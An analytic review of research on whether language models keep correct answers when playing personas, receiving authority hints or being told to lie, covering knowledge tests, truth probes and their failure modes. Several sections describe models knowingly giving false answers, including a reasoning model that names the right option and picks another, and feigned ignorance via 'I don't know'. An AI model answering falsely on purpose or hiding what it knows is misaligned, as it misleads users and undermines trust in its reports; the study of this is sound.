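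Mistral gets more questions wrong under the persona wording than under the truthful one, and the difference is too large to be chance. On TriviaQA, at most 1,683 questions went wrong under only one of the two wordings, so the net difference of 153 questions is at least 3.7 standard errors. On Natural Questions, the difference is at least 5.1 standard errors. For Gemma and Llama, the published counts are not enough to tell whether the differences are real. Even Mistral's extra errors may not come from the characters, because the persona prompts also call the questions tough or tricky, and the truthful instructions don't.

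The Alice-Bob column exceeds the truthful column by 0.3 to 2.7 points, hardly more than the loss from the persona wording. For snowballing, the excess is 3.8 to 15.3 points, so a few false answers in the prompt did far more damage than any of the characters.

### Why known answers fail on a second asking

An answer can pass the knowledge test even when the model has a substantial chance of giving a different one. Five correct samples in a row are consistent, at the usual 95% level, with a probability of answering correctly as low as 0.55. The low temperature also makes the test easier to pass. Suppose that at a temperature of 1 the model gives the correct answer with probability 0.70 and one wrong answer with probability 0.30. At a temperature of 0.5, the correct answer's probability rises to 0.84. Greedy decoding always picks the correct answer, so the question passes the whole test whenever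 all five samples are correct, which happens 43% of the time.

In an invented set of 1,000 questions, a model at a temperature of 1 answers 900 correctly with probability 0.99 and the other 100 with probability 0.70. About 943 questions pass the test, including 43 of the 100 less reliable ones. If a researcher asks those 943 again at a temperature of 1 without changing the prompt, about 22 of the "known" answers (2.3%) will be wrong.

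Simhi and colleagues avoided this sampling luck by using greedy decoding when they asked each question a second time. An exact repeat of the neutral prompt would then produce no errors, but a new wording can still flip the insecure answers. In the example, a log-odds shift of −0.85 is enough to put the rival answer ahead, and almost any rewording could shift the log-odds that much on some questions. If a new wording flipped all 43, the error rate would be 4.6%, about the same as with the truthful instruction on TriviaQA.

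The right control therefore depends on the decoding rule. If answers are sampled, repeating the neutral prompt measures how many known answers are lost by chance, but greedy decoding requires a neutral prompt in slightly different words. The study reports neither control. Its truthful setting is the closest to one, but the truthful, persona and Alice-Bob prompts each contain only one solved example, while the knowledge test had three. Some of the errors under those prompts may come from the missing examples, since the knowledge labels changed most when the test had no examples.

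The scoring could also add errors. If a base model replies to the grandmother prompt with "Well, my dear, I believe", it uses up its five tokens before reaching the answer.

### Recovering answers with an instruction

Simhi and colleagues also tested whether a corrective instruction would help. For each model, dataset and setting, they randomly sampled 500 errors where the model knew the answer and 500 where it didn't. They then added an instruction before the prompt telling the model to be factual and precise "regardless of any issues in the text".

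| Errors corrected by the instruction, persona setting (Simhi and colleagues, 2024) | Known answers | Unknown answers |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, Gemma | 21.4% | 2.2% |
| TriviaQA, Llama | 27.0% | 1.6% |
| TriviaQA, Mistral | 27.8% | 3.2% |
| Natural Questions, Gemma | 27.4% | 2.4% |
| Natural Questions, Llama | 24.4% | 1.6% |
| Natural Questions, Mistral | 35.2% | 3.0% |

Across all four settings, the instruction corrected 9% to 51% of the errors on known answers but at most 3.2% of the other errors. An instruction to be precise can't supply a missing fact, so this is good evidence that the knowledge test separates two kinds of error.

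The result is weaker evidence that the instruction itself brought the answers back. In the truthful setting, the prompt already contained nearly the same instruction, and adding it again corrected 17% to 34% of errors on known answers. Any extra sentence might change some unstable answers back to correct ones, and the study didn't test an irrelevant one. The wording of the instruction also mattered more than the researchers suggest. With different wording, the share of Mistral's snowballing errors corrected fell from 49% to 18% on TriviaQA and from 51% to 16% on Natural Questions.

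In nearly every case, the instruction failed to correct at least half of the errors on known answers, even though the model had answered each of those questions correctly six times out of six. A model may therefore still have an answer that an instruction fails to bring back.

### Confident errors on known answers

If models lose known answers only because their knowledge was insecure, they should prefer the wrong answers by a narrow margin. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, starting from 70,000 questions and adding instruction-tuned versions of the three models. They let the models write ten tokens and discarded apparent errors that might be scoring mistakes, such as answers that were synonyms of the reference answer. This removed 10% to 45% of the apparent errors, which suggests that the earlier study's rates were somewhat too high.

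The new study used the Alice-Bob setting and a child setting, in which a user who sounds like a child asks for help with "a big school project". The child setting is a rough control for Alice-Bob because both add a paragraph about schoolwork and one solved example, but the model plays a weak student only in Alice-Bob. The table shows error rates calculated from the published counts.

| Errors on known answers, instruction-tuned models (Simhi and colleagues, 2025) | Child asks | Alice-Bob | Difference, in points |
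|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, Gemma | 5.3% | 6.9% | 1.6 |
| TriviaQA, Llama | 6.7% | 8.6% | 1.9 |
| TriviaQA, Mistral | 7.5% | 7.9% | 0.4 |
| Natural Questions, Gemma | 9.5% | 14.0% | 4.6 |
| Natural Questions, Llama | 14.8% | 19.5% | 4.7 |
| Natural Questions, Mistral | 16.9% | 17.8% | 0.9 |

The Alice-Bob prompt produced the higher error rate in all six cases, and in five of the six for the base models. This is better evidence than the 2024 figures that a model loses known answers when it plays a weaker student. The loss is a few points at most, and the typing errors and the low pass mark remain possible causes.

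Simhi and colleagues measured certainty by the probability of the answer's first token, that token's lead over the next most probable one, and semantic entropy, which is low when repeated samples mean the same thing. For each measure, they chose the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 10% and 40% of the errors on known answers were on the certain side of the threshold. In the child setting, about a fifth of the instruction-tuned Mistral's errors had a first-token probability of 0.9 or more.

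Errors like these require a large shift in the model's probabilities. To go from a probability of 0.70 for the correct answer to 0.90 for a wrong one, the log-odds of the correct answer have to fall by about 3.0, over three times the shift that flips the insecure answer in the earlier example. The confident errors also tended to recur across settings. For the base Llama model on TriviaQA, 27% of the questions with a confident error in either setting had one in both, compared with the 3.6% expected if the confident errors were random subsets of the model's errors.

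However, a flawed question would produce the same pattern, and two of the study's six printed examples look flawed. One asks about the number of different species in an area. Its reference answer is "biodiversity", and "species richness" is marked false, although that is the term ecologists use. The other asks who played the mother in *Lost in Space*. The only accepted answer is June Lockhart, from the 1960s series, but the model named Molly Parker, who played her in the 2018 remake. A model can switch between two correct answers with complete confidence, so the true share of confident errors is probably lower than the reported 10% to 40%.

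Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *HACK*, tested the distinction between known and unknown answers by changing the model's activations instead of its prompt. This reduced errors on known answers by up to 22% but errors on unknown ones by less than 8%, which again suggests that the model still encodes many of the correct answers it fails to give.

### Errors that another wording corrects

Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, published in October 2026, propose working in the opposite direction. They start from a wrong answer and look for any equivalent prompt that gives the right one. The prompts they try combine paraphrases of the question, different instructions and different decoding settings, none of which adds information. Each wrong answer then receives one of three labels:

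- It is a semantic illusion if at least one of the prompts produces the correct answer.
- It is expressed uncertainty if none does, but the model says at least once that it is unsure.
- It is a confabulation if the model is wrong every time and never says it is unsure.

Kim and colleagues applied this to Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B on questions from TriviaQA and SimpleQA. When the models were instructed only to give an answer, 62% of the wrong answers were semantic illusions, 36% were confabulations and 2% were expressions of uncertainty. About ten paraphrases were enough for stable labels. Trying more prompts can turn a confabulation into a semantic illusion but never the reverse, so the share of confabulations is an upper limit on how often the model can't produce the answer.

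The share of semantic illusions also overstates how often the model has a correct answer available, because one correct answer among many attempts is enough for the label. Zheng and colleagues similarly counted a question as answerable if at least one of 162 roles produced the right answer. On the typical semantic illusion, Gemma answered 17% of the paraphrases correctly and Llama 13%, so a user who asked once would usually get a wrong answer with or without a persona.

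The labels predict which errors are easier to correct. Seven published methods that rely on estimates of a model's uncertainty corrected 30% of the semantic illusions they detected and 4% of the confabulations. Known and unknown answers showed a similar gap under the corrective instruction.

A researcher could apply the same idea to errors made under a persona by asking each question again with reworded neutral prompts. If nearly all of these prompts produce the right answer, the persona kept the user from getting an answer the model had available. If one in ten does, the model couldn't answer the question reliably even without the persona. If none does, the error counts as a knowledge gap.

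### Answers a model can rank but not produce

Asking in many different ways still only tests what a model will say. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, looked for facts that a model holds but doesn't express. They define knowledge of a fact as the ability to score correct answers above wrong ones:

K = (correct–wrong pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all correct–wrong pairs)

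If the candidates are two wordings of the correct answer and five wrong answers, there are ten pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. A model that ranks the correct answer higher in eight of them has a K of 0.8.

Gekhman and colleagues used two external scores: the probability of the model writing an answer, and the probability of it replying "True" when asked whether the answer was correct. They also used an internal score from a linear classifier trained on the model's activations for other questions. They compared the three scores on about 1,700 questions about spouses, authors, manufacturers and record labels, using 1,000 sampled answers to each question as candidates.

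In all three models tested, measured knowledge was higher with the inside score than with any outside score. The relative gap averaged 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. In 9% of the questions, the model never produced the correct answer in 1,000 attempts, but the classifier ranked it above every wrong answer once it was added to the list by hand.

These answers were not available in the sense that matters for personas, because a neutral prompt would almost never have produced them. But the result limits what a failed knowledge test can show. An answer counts as "unknown" if the model doesn't give it when asked, even though the model may still have some information about it. People have a similar gap between recall and recognition, as when someone can't name a book's author but picks the right name from a list.

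### Taking away "I don't know"

One test for feigned ignorance is to ask the same multiple-choice questions with and without an "I don't know" option. If two versions of a model are equally accurate without the option, but one chooses "I don't know" more often when it is available, they differ in their willingness to answer.

Wu, Li and colleagues ran this test on fine-tuned models in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (October 2026). They trained one version of each model on 343 short reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus, written as if by someone who believes they are incapable. They trained another version on reactions to the same events, written as if by someone who believes they are capable. They then tested both versions on 817 multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA.

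| Wu and colleagues | Correct without the option: incapable | Correct without the option: capable | "I don't know" where both were correct: incapable | "I don't know" where both were correct: capable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, first training run | 54.5% | 52.3% | 9.8% | 3.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, second run | 52.0% | 53.0% | 12.1% | 4.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, third run | 53.9% | 53.2% | 12.9% | 3.7% |
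| Qwen3-8B | 62.7% | 60.6% | 20.3% | 3.6% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 63.4% | 65.2% | 14.7% | 3.6% |

The two versions were about equally accurate when "I don't know" wasn't an answer option. When it was added, the incapable version gave it 2.7 to 5.6 times as much probability as the other version did on questions that both had answered correctly. The incapable version probably didn't pick up the phrase from its training examples, because only four of the 343 contained it.

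Some of the answers the test counts as known will have been guesses, because each version had to choose the correct option only once and could not decline. When a model would only be guessing, "I don't know" is the honest answer. Requiring both versions to be correct removes some guesses, but both come from the same original model and so tend to guess alike. The researchers added this analysis after their main results, and it has no neutral version for comparison, so it can't show whether the training made one version more hesitant or the other less so.

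Wu and colleagues obtained a similar effect with prompts. Describing the model as incapable instead of capable raised the probability of "I don't know" by 7 to 13 points in Gemma-4-E4B, 4 to 9 points in Qwen3.5-9B and 3 to 4 points in Llama. The rise in Qwen3-8B was at most about 2 points, which they don't count as reproducing the effect. For the fine-tuned versions, they also report results on questions the models answered correctly when "I don't know" wasn't an option, but this check remains to be done for persona prompts.

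Kim and colleagues also got different results when one of their instructions told the model to say "I don't know" if uncertain. Confabulations fell from 36% to 4% of wrong answers, and expressed uncertainty rose from 2% to 32%. Semantic illusions stayed at about the same level. The labels partly guarantee this stability, because a question the model answers correctly under one wording counts as a semantic illusion however often the model says "I don't know" to the others. The result therefore doesn't establish that the models admitted ignorance only where they were ignorant.

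### A protocol for persona experiments

A persona experiment could combine these tests in four steps.

1. **Test knowledge.** Ask each question 20 times with a neutral prompt at a temperature of 1, spread over about ten rewordings. Keep the questions the model gets right at least 18 times. Set that threshold in advance, and remove questions with more than one defensible answer.
2. **Measure the baseline.** Ask the remaining questions again with the same neutral prompts and use only these new answers as the baseline.
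3. **Add the persona and a control.** Ask the same questions with the persona prompt and with a control prompt of similar length. Use the same number of solved examples, answer format and number of samples for both. A second control could assign an identity that implies nothing about knowledge, such as a name.
4. **Restore the neutral prompt.** Ask the questions once more in new conversations without the persona. Accuracy should return to the baseline. If it doesn't, something else has changed, such as the version of the model that a company is running.

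Asking the question again without the persona in a new conversation keeps the persona's wrong answer out of the prompt. If a researcher instead told the model to drop the role and answer again in the same conversation, the wrong answer would still be there, and the snowballing results show that false answers in a prompt cause errors by themselves.

At each step, the researcher should count correct answers, false answers and non-answers separately. The table gives invented results for questions that passed the knowledge test.

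| Invented results | Correct | False | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral, used to select the questions | 98% | 2% | 0% |
| Neutral, new samples | 95% | 4% | 1% |
| Control prompt | 92% | 6% | 2% |
| Persona prompt | 80% | 11% | 9% |
| Neutral, restored | 95% | 4% | 1% |

A comparison with the answers used for selection would suggest that the persona lowers accuracy by 18 points. The drop is 15 points when compared with new neutral samples and 12 when compared with the control prompt. Of those 12 points, five are additional false answers and seven are additional non-answers. For multiple-choice questions, asking again without the "I don't know" option would show how many of the unanswered questions the model could have got right.

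The number of questions matters as much as the design. With one greedy answer per question and error rates of about 5%, as on TriviaQA in the 2024 study, the standard error of the difference between two prompts could be as high as 1.5 points for 500 known questions, but at most about 0.5 points for 5,000. An excess of one point, like Mistral's under the persona wording, would be undetectable with 500 questions and only just detectable with 5,000.

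## Historical characters and the model's internal representation of truth

If a model gives a correct answer, stops giving it under a persona, and gives it again when the persona is removed, its weights must have held the knowledge throughout. While playing the persona, the model may work out the correct answer and say something else, or it may not work it out at all. Sturgeon and colleagues, whose Darwin persona denied all knowledge of DNA, tried to find out which by measuring what a model represents as true while it plays someone from the past.

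Historical characters suit this purpose because their mistakes are on record. An educated Victorian, for example, would have accepted that light travels through a substance called the luminiferous aether, whereas nobody knows exactly what a toddler believes about chemistry. Sturgeon and colleagues used ten real people, from Herodotus to Richard Nixon, and five general types, such as a Victorian spiritualist and a 1930s radio engineer. They mainly used Llama 3.3 70B and repeated parts of the study on the much smaller Qwen 3 8B. They don't report testing each claim with a neutral prompt, so they are assuming that a modern model would label these old beliefs false when it isn't playing a character.

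### How a truth probe works

To train the classifier that serves as their truth probe, Sturgeon and colleagues ran the model, without a persona, on 800 true and 800 false statements of simple facts. They recorded the activations at the last token of each statement and used logistic regression to find the weights w and offset b that best separate the two groups:

score = w · h + b

Here h is the list of activations at one layer. The score is the log-odds that the statement is true, so a positive score means "probably true", and an increase of 0.86 multiplies the odds by about 2.4.

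The researchers read the probe under a persona by giving the model a persona prompt, putting a new statement in the user's message and computing the probe's score at the statement's last token. The model didn't have to reply.

A single score is hard to interpret, because a persona prompt adds text and so may raise or lower the score of every statement. Sturgeon and colleagues therefore compared two kinds of false claim. Darwin would have believed that the aether transmits light, but he would have rejected the claim that the Sun orbits the Earth. Each persona had 120 claims of each kind, on matched topics. The main measure, which they call the protection gap, is

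gap = (persona score − neutral score) for believed claims − (persona score − neutral score) for rejected claims

An influence that moves all false claims equally does not change the gap between believed and rejected claims. A positive gap means the persona prompt raised the believed claims relative to the rejected ones, much as a political persona can favour errors that suit its side.

### A gap of +0.86 and what it leaves out

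The persona prompts changed how Llama presented itself, though it adopted the characters' identities more fully than their opinions. Sturgeon and colleagues asked each persona five questions about its identity, such as its name and birthplace, five times each, and a second model judged all of Llama's answers to be in character. On open-ended questions about the persona's worldview, Llama averaged 59 on a scale from 0 (a generic assistant) to 100 (deeply in character).

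At Layer 56 of Llama, the protection gap under these prompts was +0.86, and it was positive for all 15 personas. The gap is a difference between two changes, so it doesn't mean that the false claims moved 0.86 towards the truth. The researchers report the absolute changes for Layer 30, and these were all away from the truth.

| Kind of statement (Sturgeon and colleagues, Llama, Layer 30) | Change in score under a persona prompt |
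|---|---|
| Simple facts, true in any era | −2.38 |
| Obvious falsehoods | −1.99 |
| False, and the persona would reject it | −1.88 |
| True, but unknown in the persona's time | −1.73 |
| True, and the persona would accept it | −1.61 |
| False, and the persona would believe it | −0.91 |

With the persona, the probe's truth score fell by 0.91 for the believed falsehoods and by 1.88 for the rejected ones, a gap of +0.97 at this layer. The persona therefore slightly lowered the score of false beliefs, but by less than it lowered everything else.

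The general drop probably comes from the change in the surrounding text, because scores fell the most for simple facts, which a Darwin prompt gives a model no reason to doubt. If we treat that drop as background, the falsehoods the persona would believe also moved 0.70 closer to the truths it would accept, which would be a sizeable change.

However, the readings at this layer aren't reliable. When the researchers put ordinary statements in chat format, the probe at Llama's Layers 24 to 30 ranked true ones above false ones no better than chance. At Layer 56, it ranked a random true statement above a random false one 92% of the time, so they took their main result from that layer. They report that the believed and rejected falsehoods still had similar scores there under the persona.

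The gap of +0.86 appears small compared with the difference between true and false statements. The researchers also use a calibrated scale on which the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1. For one of their training methods, they report a Layer 56 gap of +0.56 in what appear to be raw scores and +0.04 on the calibrated scale. If the same conversion holds for prompting, +0.86 is about 0.06 on the calibrated scale, or 6% of the distance from false to true. This supports their conclusion that prompting changes the model's output with little change in what it represents as true.

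On Qwen, the calibrated gap under prompting was +0.033, and it was positive for only nine of the 15 personas. If each persona's gap were equally likely to be positive or negative, nine or more would be positive about 30% of the time.

Some of the gap also appears without the right persona. Sturgeon and colleagues tried a different method, in which they left the character unnamed and put 32 questions and answers about the character's life in the conversation. This gave Llama a gap of +0.88. Facts from the other characters' lives gave +0.67, and encyclopaedia facts about topics such as Antarctica gave about +0.35. These figures match the ones for Layer 30, so the same doubt applies to them, but most of the effect seems not to depend on who the character is. For Qwen, only the matching facts produced a positive gap. The researchers did not run a control like this for the persona prompts.

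They also looked for the opposite effect, in which a persona lowers the scores of truths the character would have rejected, such as continental drift for Darwin. The scores of these truths did not fall significantly more under a persona prompt than those of truths the character would have accepted. So a model that denies a modern fact in character doesn't seem to represent it as especially false, though this comparison also comes from Layer 30, and the topics weren't matched.

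### Prompting compared with training

Training can change a model more deeply than a prompt does, so its effects give some idea of what a real change in represented truth would look like. In the lightest form of training, Sturgeon and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on 300 questions answered in character. Falsehoods that the persona would believe then moved 0.05 towards the true end of the calibrated scale.

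The claims about the aether ended up at 0.43, so they had started at about 0.38. That is high for false claims, and it illustrates the researchers' caveat that the probe may respond partly to how plausible a statement sounds. The aether was a respectable scientific theory, and sentences about it probably resemble true sentences more than "the Sun orbits the Earth" does.

To check that the probe wasn't just detecting what the character would endorse, Sturgeon and colleagues trained a second classifier to distinguish falsehoods the character believed from those the character rejected. It was right 95% of the time, and its direction in the network was almost exactly perpendicular to the truth probe's. Endorsement is therefore unlikely to explain the truth scores, but plausibility still could.

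Open Character Training, a more intensive method, starts with a short written description of the character's voice and worldview. The developers train the model to prefer replies that fit this description, then train it on text in which the character describes itself.

The comparison case is emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow set of harmful examples behaves badly in many unrelated situations. The researchers trained Llama on bad medical advice. Afterward, 6% of its replies to open-ended questions were misaligned. They then measured its scores for false claims that deny historical atrocities or praise the people responsible.

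To test whether a model would stand by a falsehood, the researchers inserted one into the conversation as the model's own earlier reply. They then asked the model whether it was sure, given that many experts disagree. In a separate test, they asked it a question whose answer depends on the false claim.

| Llama 3.3 70B (Sturgeon and colleagues) | Movement of false claims towards truth | Defended when challenged | Used in later reasoning |
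|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on a persona | +0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Open Character Training | +0.124 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The middle figure in the first column, +0.124, is ambiguous because the paper describes it as a movement in one place and as a gap between two kinds of false claim in another. The other two figures are movements, but for very different claims. Nobody knows how far the scores of a model trained on bad medical advice would have moved for claims about the aether. Its scores for ordinary factual falsehoods, such as Paris being the capital of Germany, moved by only +0.01.

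The amount of training matters too. When the researchers trained Llama on 7,049 examples of either kind, the relevant false claims moved by +0.17 for a character based on Ada Lovelace and by +0.44 for bad medical advice. That difference is still large, but it didn't hold in Qwen, where 4,000 examples gave +0.07 for the character and +0.03 for the medical advice.

After persona fine-tuning, the rates at which models defended false claims were consistent with the probe readings. Llama defended the character's false beliefs 14.2% of the time, true claims 64.9% of the time, and falsehoods the character would reject 0.5% of the time. The rate for the character's false beliefs rose with each heavier method, and was lower with a prompt alone.

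The 56% for emergent misalignment is harder to interpret because it averages 13 topics, including ordinary facts, and the model defended falsehoods at high rates on all of them. Sturgeon and colleagues concede in an appendix that the test therefore measures general rigidity. The model's internal scores moved mainly on the atrocity claims, so its defense of falsehoods on other topics can't be a sign that it represented them as true.

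Withdrawing a claim when challenged is also weaker evidence of hidden knowledge than it appears. In an online summary of the study, Sturgeon and colleagues quote the fine-tuned Darwin withdrawing his claim about the aether, saying he is no physicist. The model stays in character as it does so, and the Darwin prompt describes him as modest and willing to acknowledge uncertainty, so the withdrawal could be part of the role.

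### False answers in the model's own words

The study's other main limit is that the researchers supplied the statements and put them in the user's message, so the probe measures how the model represents claims it reads. Sturgeon and colleagues report similar results with the statements in the model's own turn, but the model still hadn't chosen to say them.

A later experiment, in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026), used false answers that the models had written themselves. It collected 8,916 answers from Llama 3.3 70B and two Gemma models. The 15 personas included a flat-earther, a Party member from George Orwell's *1984*, and five historical characters, such as a medieval physician and an astronomer who follows Ptolemy. Their prompts were short, such as "You are a dogmatic Ptolemaic astronomer", and did not specify what the model should believe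 about the questions.

The models agreed that the Earth travels around the Sun once a year when they answered as a helpful assistant, but denied it when they answered as the astronomer. The dataset contains 1,486 questions of this kind. The researchers sampled the assistant's answer to each question five times to make sure it was consistently correct. These are clear cases of a persona making a model give a worse answer than one it had available. However, the dataset can't show how often this happens, because the researchers kept a question only if all three models gave the false answer in character.

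They then tested whether probes could still distinguish the true answers from the false ones. At first, each answer followed the prompt that had produced it. A probe could succeed by detecting the prompt, so they also placed both answers after the persona prompt. In another test, the true answer broke an instruction that the false one followed. For example, they asked for the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets and compared "(13)" with "[11]".

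The table shows how often a probe ranked a true answer above a false one in Llama, where 0.5 is chance.

| Training data for the probe (von Klinski and colleagues) | Each answer after its own prompt | Both after the persona prompt | True answer breaks an instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain statements | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.070 |
| The same statements in chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Chat format, plus cases with an order to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

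The probe in the last row separated true answers from false ones almost perfectly when the model was prompted to adopt a persona such as a flat-earther. At least in these cases, the difference between true and false was still readable in the network when the model answered falsely.

The last column gives reason for caution about truth probes in general. The probes in the first two rows nearly always ranked a false answer that followed the instructions above a true answer that didn't, so they had evidently learned to detect something closer to "the answer this prompt calls for". In ordinary training data the true answer is also the one the prompt calls for, so training doesn't teach the probe to distinguish them. Sturgeon and colleagues' probe is most like the one in the first row. It passed their check on ordinary statements in chat format, but they didn't test it where truth and instructions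 conflict.

The best result may be flawed because the true answers came from the helpful assistant and the false ones from the persona, so they also differ in style. The assistant cites overwhelming evidence for the Moon landing, while the conspiracy theorist calls it "obvious" that the government faked it. The probe was trained on short factual statements, so there is no clear reason it would respond to tone, but the experiment can't rule this out. The probe also read the activations at the end of the answer, after the model had already produced it.

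### Readings that reverse during a conversation

Evidence from longer role-play suggests the opposite. In one experiment in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026), Lampinen, Li and colleagues gave Gemma 3 27B a scripted conversation in which it appeared to praise the spiritual power of chakras and ended by calling itself a god. They then asked it yes-or-no questions.

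The model answered 77.8% of questions about chakras correctly before the conversation and none afterwards. Its accuracy on general science questions fell only from 99% to 95%.

Lampinen and colleagues had trained a classifier to separate true answers from false ones, and they recorded its scores while the model was processing the word "yes" or "no". For each question, they subtracted the false answer's score from the true answer's. After the chakra conversation, the difference was still positive for general questions but had become negative for questions about chakras, meaning that the classifier scored the false answers higher than the true ones.

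Telling the model that it was "opposite day" had reversed an earlier version of the classifier, so they added opposite-day examples to the training data. Similar additions fixed the probe in the study by von Klinski and colleagues, but here the classifier's readings on chakras still reversed.

In another script, two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, and the readings swung back and forth as the model took each side. A model's beliefs are unlikely to change that often, and Lampinen and colleagues conclude that the readings depend on the role it is playing. Science-fiction stories presented openly as fiction had much less effect on the readings.

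The two studies differ in their models, probes and questions, but the length of the role-play may matter most. Truth could still be detected in the model's internal representations after a one-line persona prompt, but not after several turns of apparently committed role-play, at least with the classifier used there. Neither team tested the other's setting. Sturgeon and colleagues found little internal change, but that may not hold in a long conversation with a model playing Darwin.

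### Models told to lie

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which offers a different view of the process. In *Reasoning-Token Spikes Under Prompted Untruthful Responses in Large Language Models*, Morales, Dominik and colleagues (October 2026) gave three of these models 210 four-option questions. The system prompt told each model to play a truth-teller, a liar or a "bullshitter", defined as someone who speaks without regard for the truth.

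The models chose the correct option at least 99.9% of the time when prompted as truth-tellers and a wrong one 96.3% to 97.5% of the time when prompted as liars. Guessing would be wrong only about 75% of the time, so the models prompted as liars must have used information about which option was correct to avoid it.

Lying also took more reasoning. The liar used about 11% more reasoning tokens than the truth-teller in Gemma, twice as many in OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS, and about three times as many in Qwen. The figure for Gemma leaves out replies with no reasoning, which made up 28% of the truth-teller's replies and 6% of the liar's.

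In some of the written reasoning, a model identifies the correct answer and then rejects it. In one case, GPT-OSS stated that the correct answer was D, noted that a liar must give a false answer, and chose A. Morales and colleagues call these examples anecdotal because they didn't count how often such cases occur.

The extra tokens are weaker evidence that the models were suppressing the truth. The indifferent character does not need to find the correct answer and then avoid it, yet it used about as many tokens as the liar in Gemma and GPT-OSS, and 29% more than the liar in Qwen. Some of the extra reasoning went into working out what the role required, or whether the prompt was a test of the model's safety training. The instructions for the indifferent role also told the model to think carefully, which contradicted the role.

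The results apply most directly to roles that require falsehood, because a liar has to identify the truth to avoid it. A model playing a medieval physician, however, could answer from its knowledge of medieval medicine without working out the modern answer.

### Wrong hints from medical authorities

The strongest claim that a correct answer can disappear from the network comes from an experiment without a persona prompt. In *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy* (July 2026), Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen gave three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters four-option questions from the US medical licensing exam. After the options, they added a hint that someone thought the answer was, for example, B. This was a first-year medical student, a third-year student, a chief resident or a board-certified physician, and the suggested answer was always wrong.

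The models adopted wrong answers more often when the hint came from someone with higher standing. On questions they had answered correctly without a hint, accuracy fell to 15% for Llama, 29% for Qwen and 34% for Gemma when a physician suggested a wrong answer. The same wrong answer from a first-year student had little effect.

Joswin and colleagues trained probes to predict the letter of the correct option from the activations, using only runs without a hint, and then applied them to runs with the physician's hint. The probes' accuracy fell from above 90% to about 5% in the later layers on questions where the hint had changed Gemma's answer, but they still worked on questions where Gemma had kept its answer despite the hint. Simple and more flexible probes failed in the same way, and the researchers conclude that the hint erases the correct answer from the model's internal representation.

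The probes' 5% accuracy is hard to reconcile with erasure. If the activations contained no information about the correct letter, the probes would be right about 25% of the time by chance. A score of 5% means that they were reliably reading some other letter, and Joswin and colleagues say that the hinted answer now occupies the place the probes read from.

A simpler explanation is that the probes had learned to detect the letter the model was about to give. Without a hint, that letter was correct on every question in this test, so a probe for the model's choice and a probe for the correct answer would have scored equally well. Once the hint changed the choice, a probe for the choice would score close to zero. Von Klinski and colleagues' results show how misleading such low scores can be. Some of their probes also scored far below chance, but probes trained on better data detected the distinction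 that the earlier ones had missed.

One of the paper's examples counts more directly against erasure. When Gemma reasoned in writing about a patient with untreated diabetes, it concluded both with and without a hint that the urine would be low in bicarbonate. It chose the matching option without the hint, but with the hint it chose an option listing high bicarbonate.

Another example looks more like a real change in reasoning. The question described a newborn whose nappies smelled of caramel. Without a hint, Qwen correctly recognised this as a sign of maple syrup urine disease. After a hint that favoured a treatment for a different disease, it wrote that the smell was a sign of that disease. The false claim is in the reasoning itself, so the model isn't simply working out the right answer and then writing down another letter. Its weights still hold the correct fact, because it states that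 fact when there is no hint.

### Why a role and a hint can have different effects

The persona results suggest that the correct answer remains in the network, while the hint results suggest that it vanishes. This apparent conflict may arise because persona prompts and hints give a model different reasons to change its answer. Telling a model to be Darwin only changes what it should say, without providing evidence that the aether exists. A hint that gives a physician's opinion does provide evidence about the answer, and a model could sensibly take it into account.

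Suppose a model gives the correct option C a probability of 0.50 and option B 0.20, and a physician who is right 80% of the time says B. If the physician's errors are spread evenly over the three wrong options, the chance of hearing "B" is 0.80 when B is correct and about 0.067 when C is. The odds of B against C become

(0.20 × 0.80) : (0.50 × 0.067) ≈ 4.8 : 1

so the model ought to switch to B, even though that happens to be wrong. If it had started with a probability of 0.99 for C and divided the rest evenly among the other three options, C would still be ahead by about 25 to 1.

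The models in this experiment got only about 60% of the exam questions right without a hint, and a single correct answer was enough for a question to count as known. The models were probably unsure of many of those answers, so it would be reasonable for their internal estimates to change on those questions. A model has no comparable doubt about the Ptolemaic astronomer's question on the Earth and the Sun, and the prompt offers no new evidence, so there is much less reason for its representation of the truth to change.

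The two studies also took their measurements at different points. Sturgeon and colleagues measured how a model represents a claim it has just read, while Joswin and colleagues measured the activations just before the model answers with a letter. The measurements would both be correct if a model playing Darwin represented the aether as false while reading about it, but had activations dominated by the answer "yes" a few tokens later.

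The findings would conflict only if the correct answer could still be read under a persona but not under a hint, using a probe that can distinguish the correct answer from the one the model is about to give. Joswin and colleagues could have trained such a probe on some of the questions where the hint changed the answer and tested it on the others. Without that test, their results show that the hint overrides the model's choice in the later layers, but not that it erases the correct answer.
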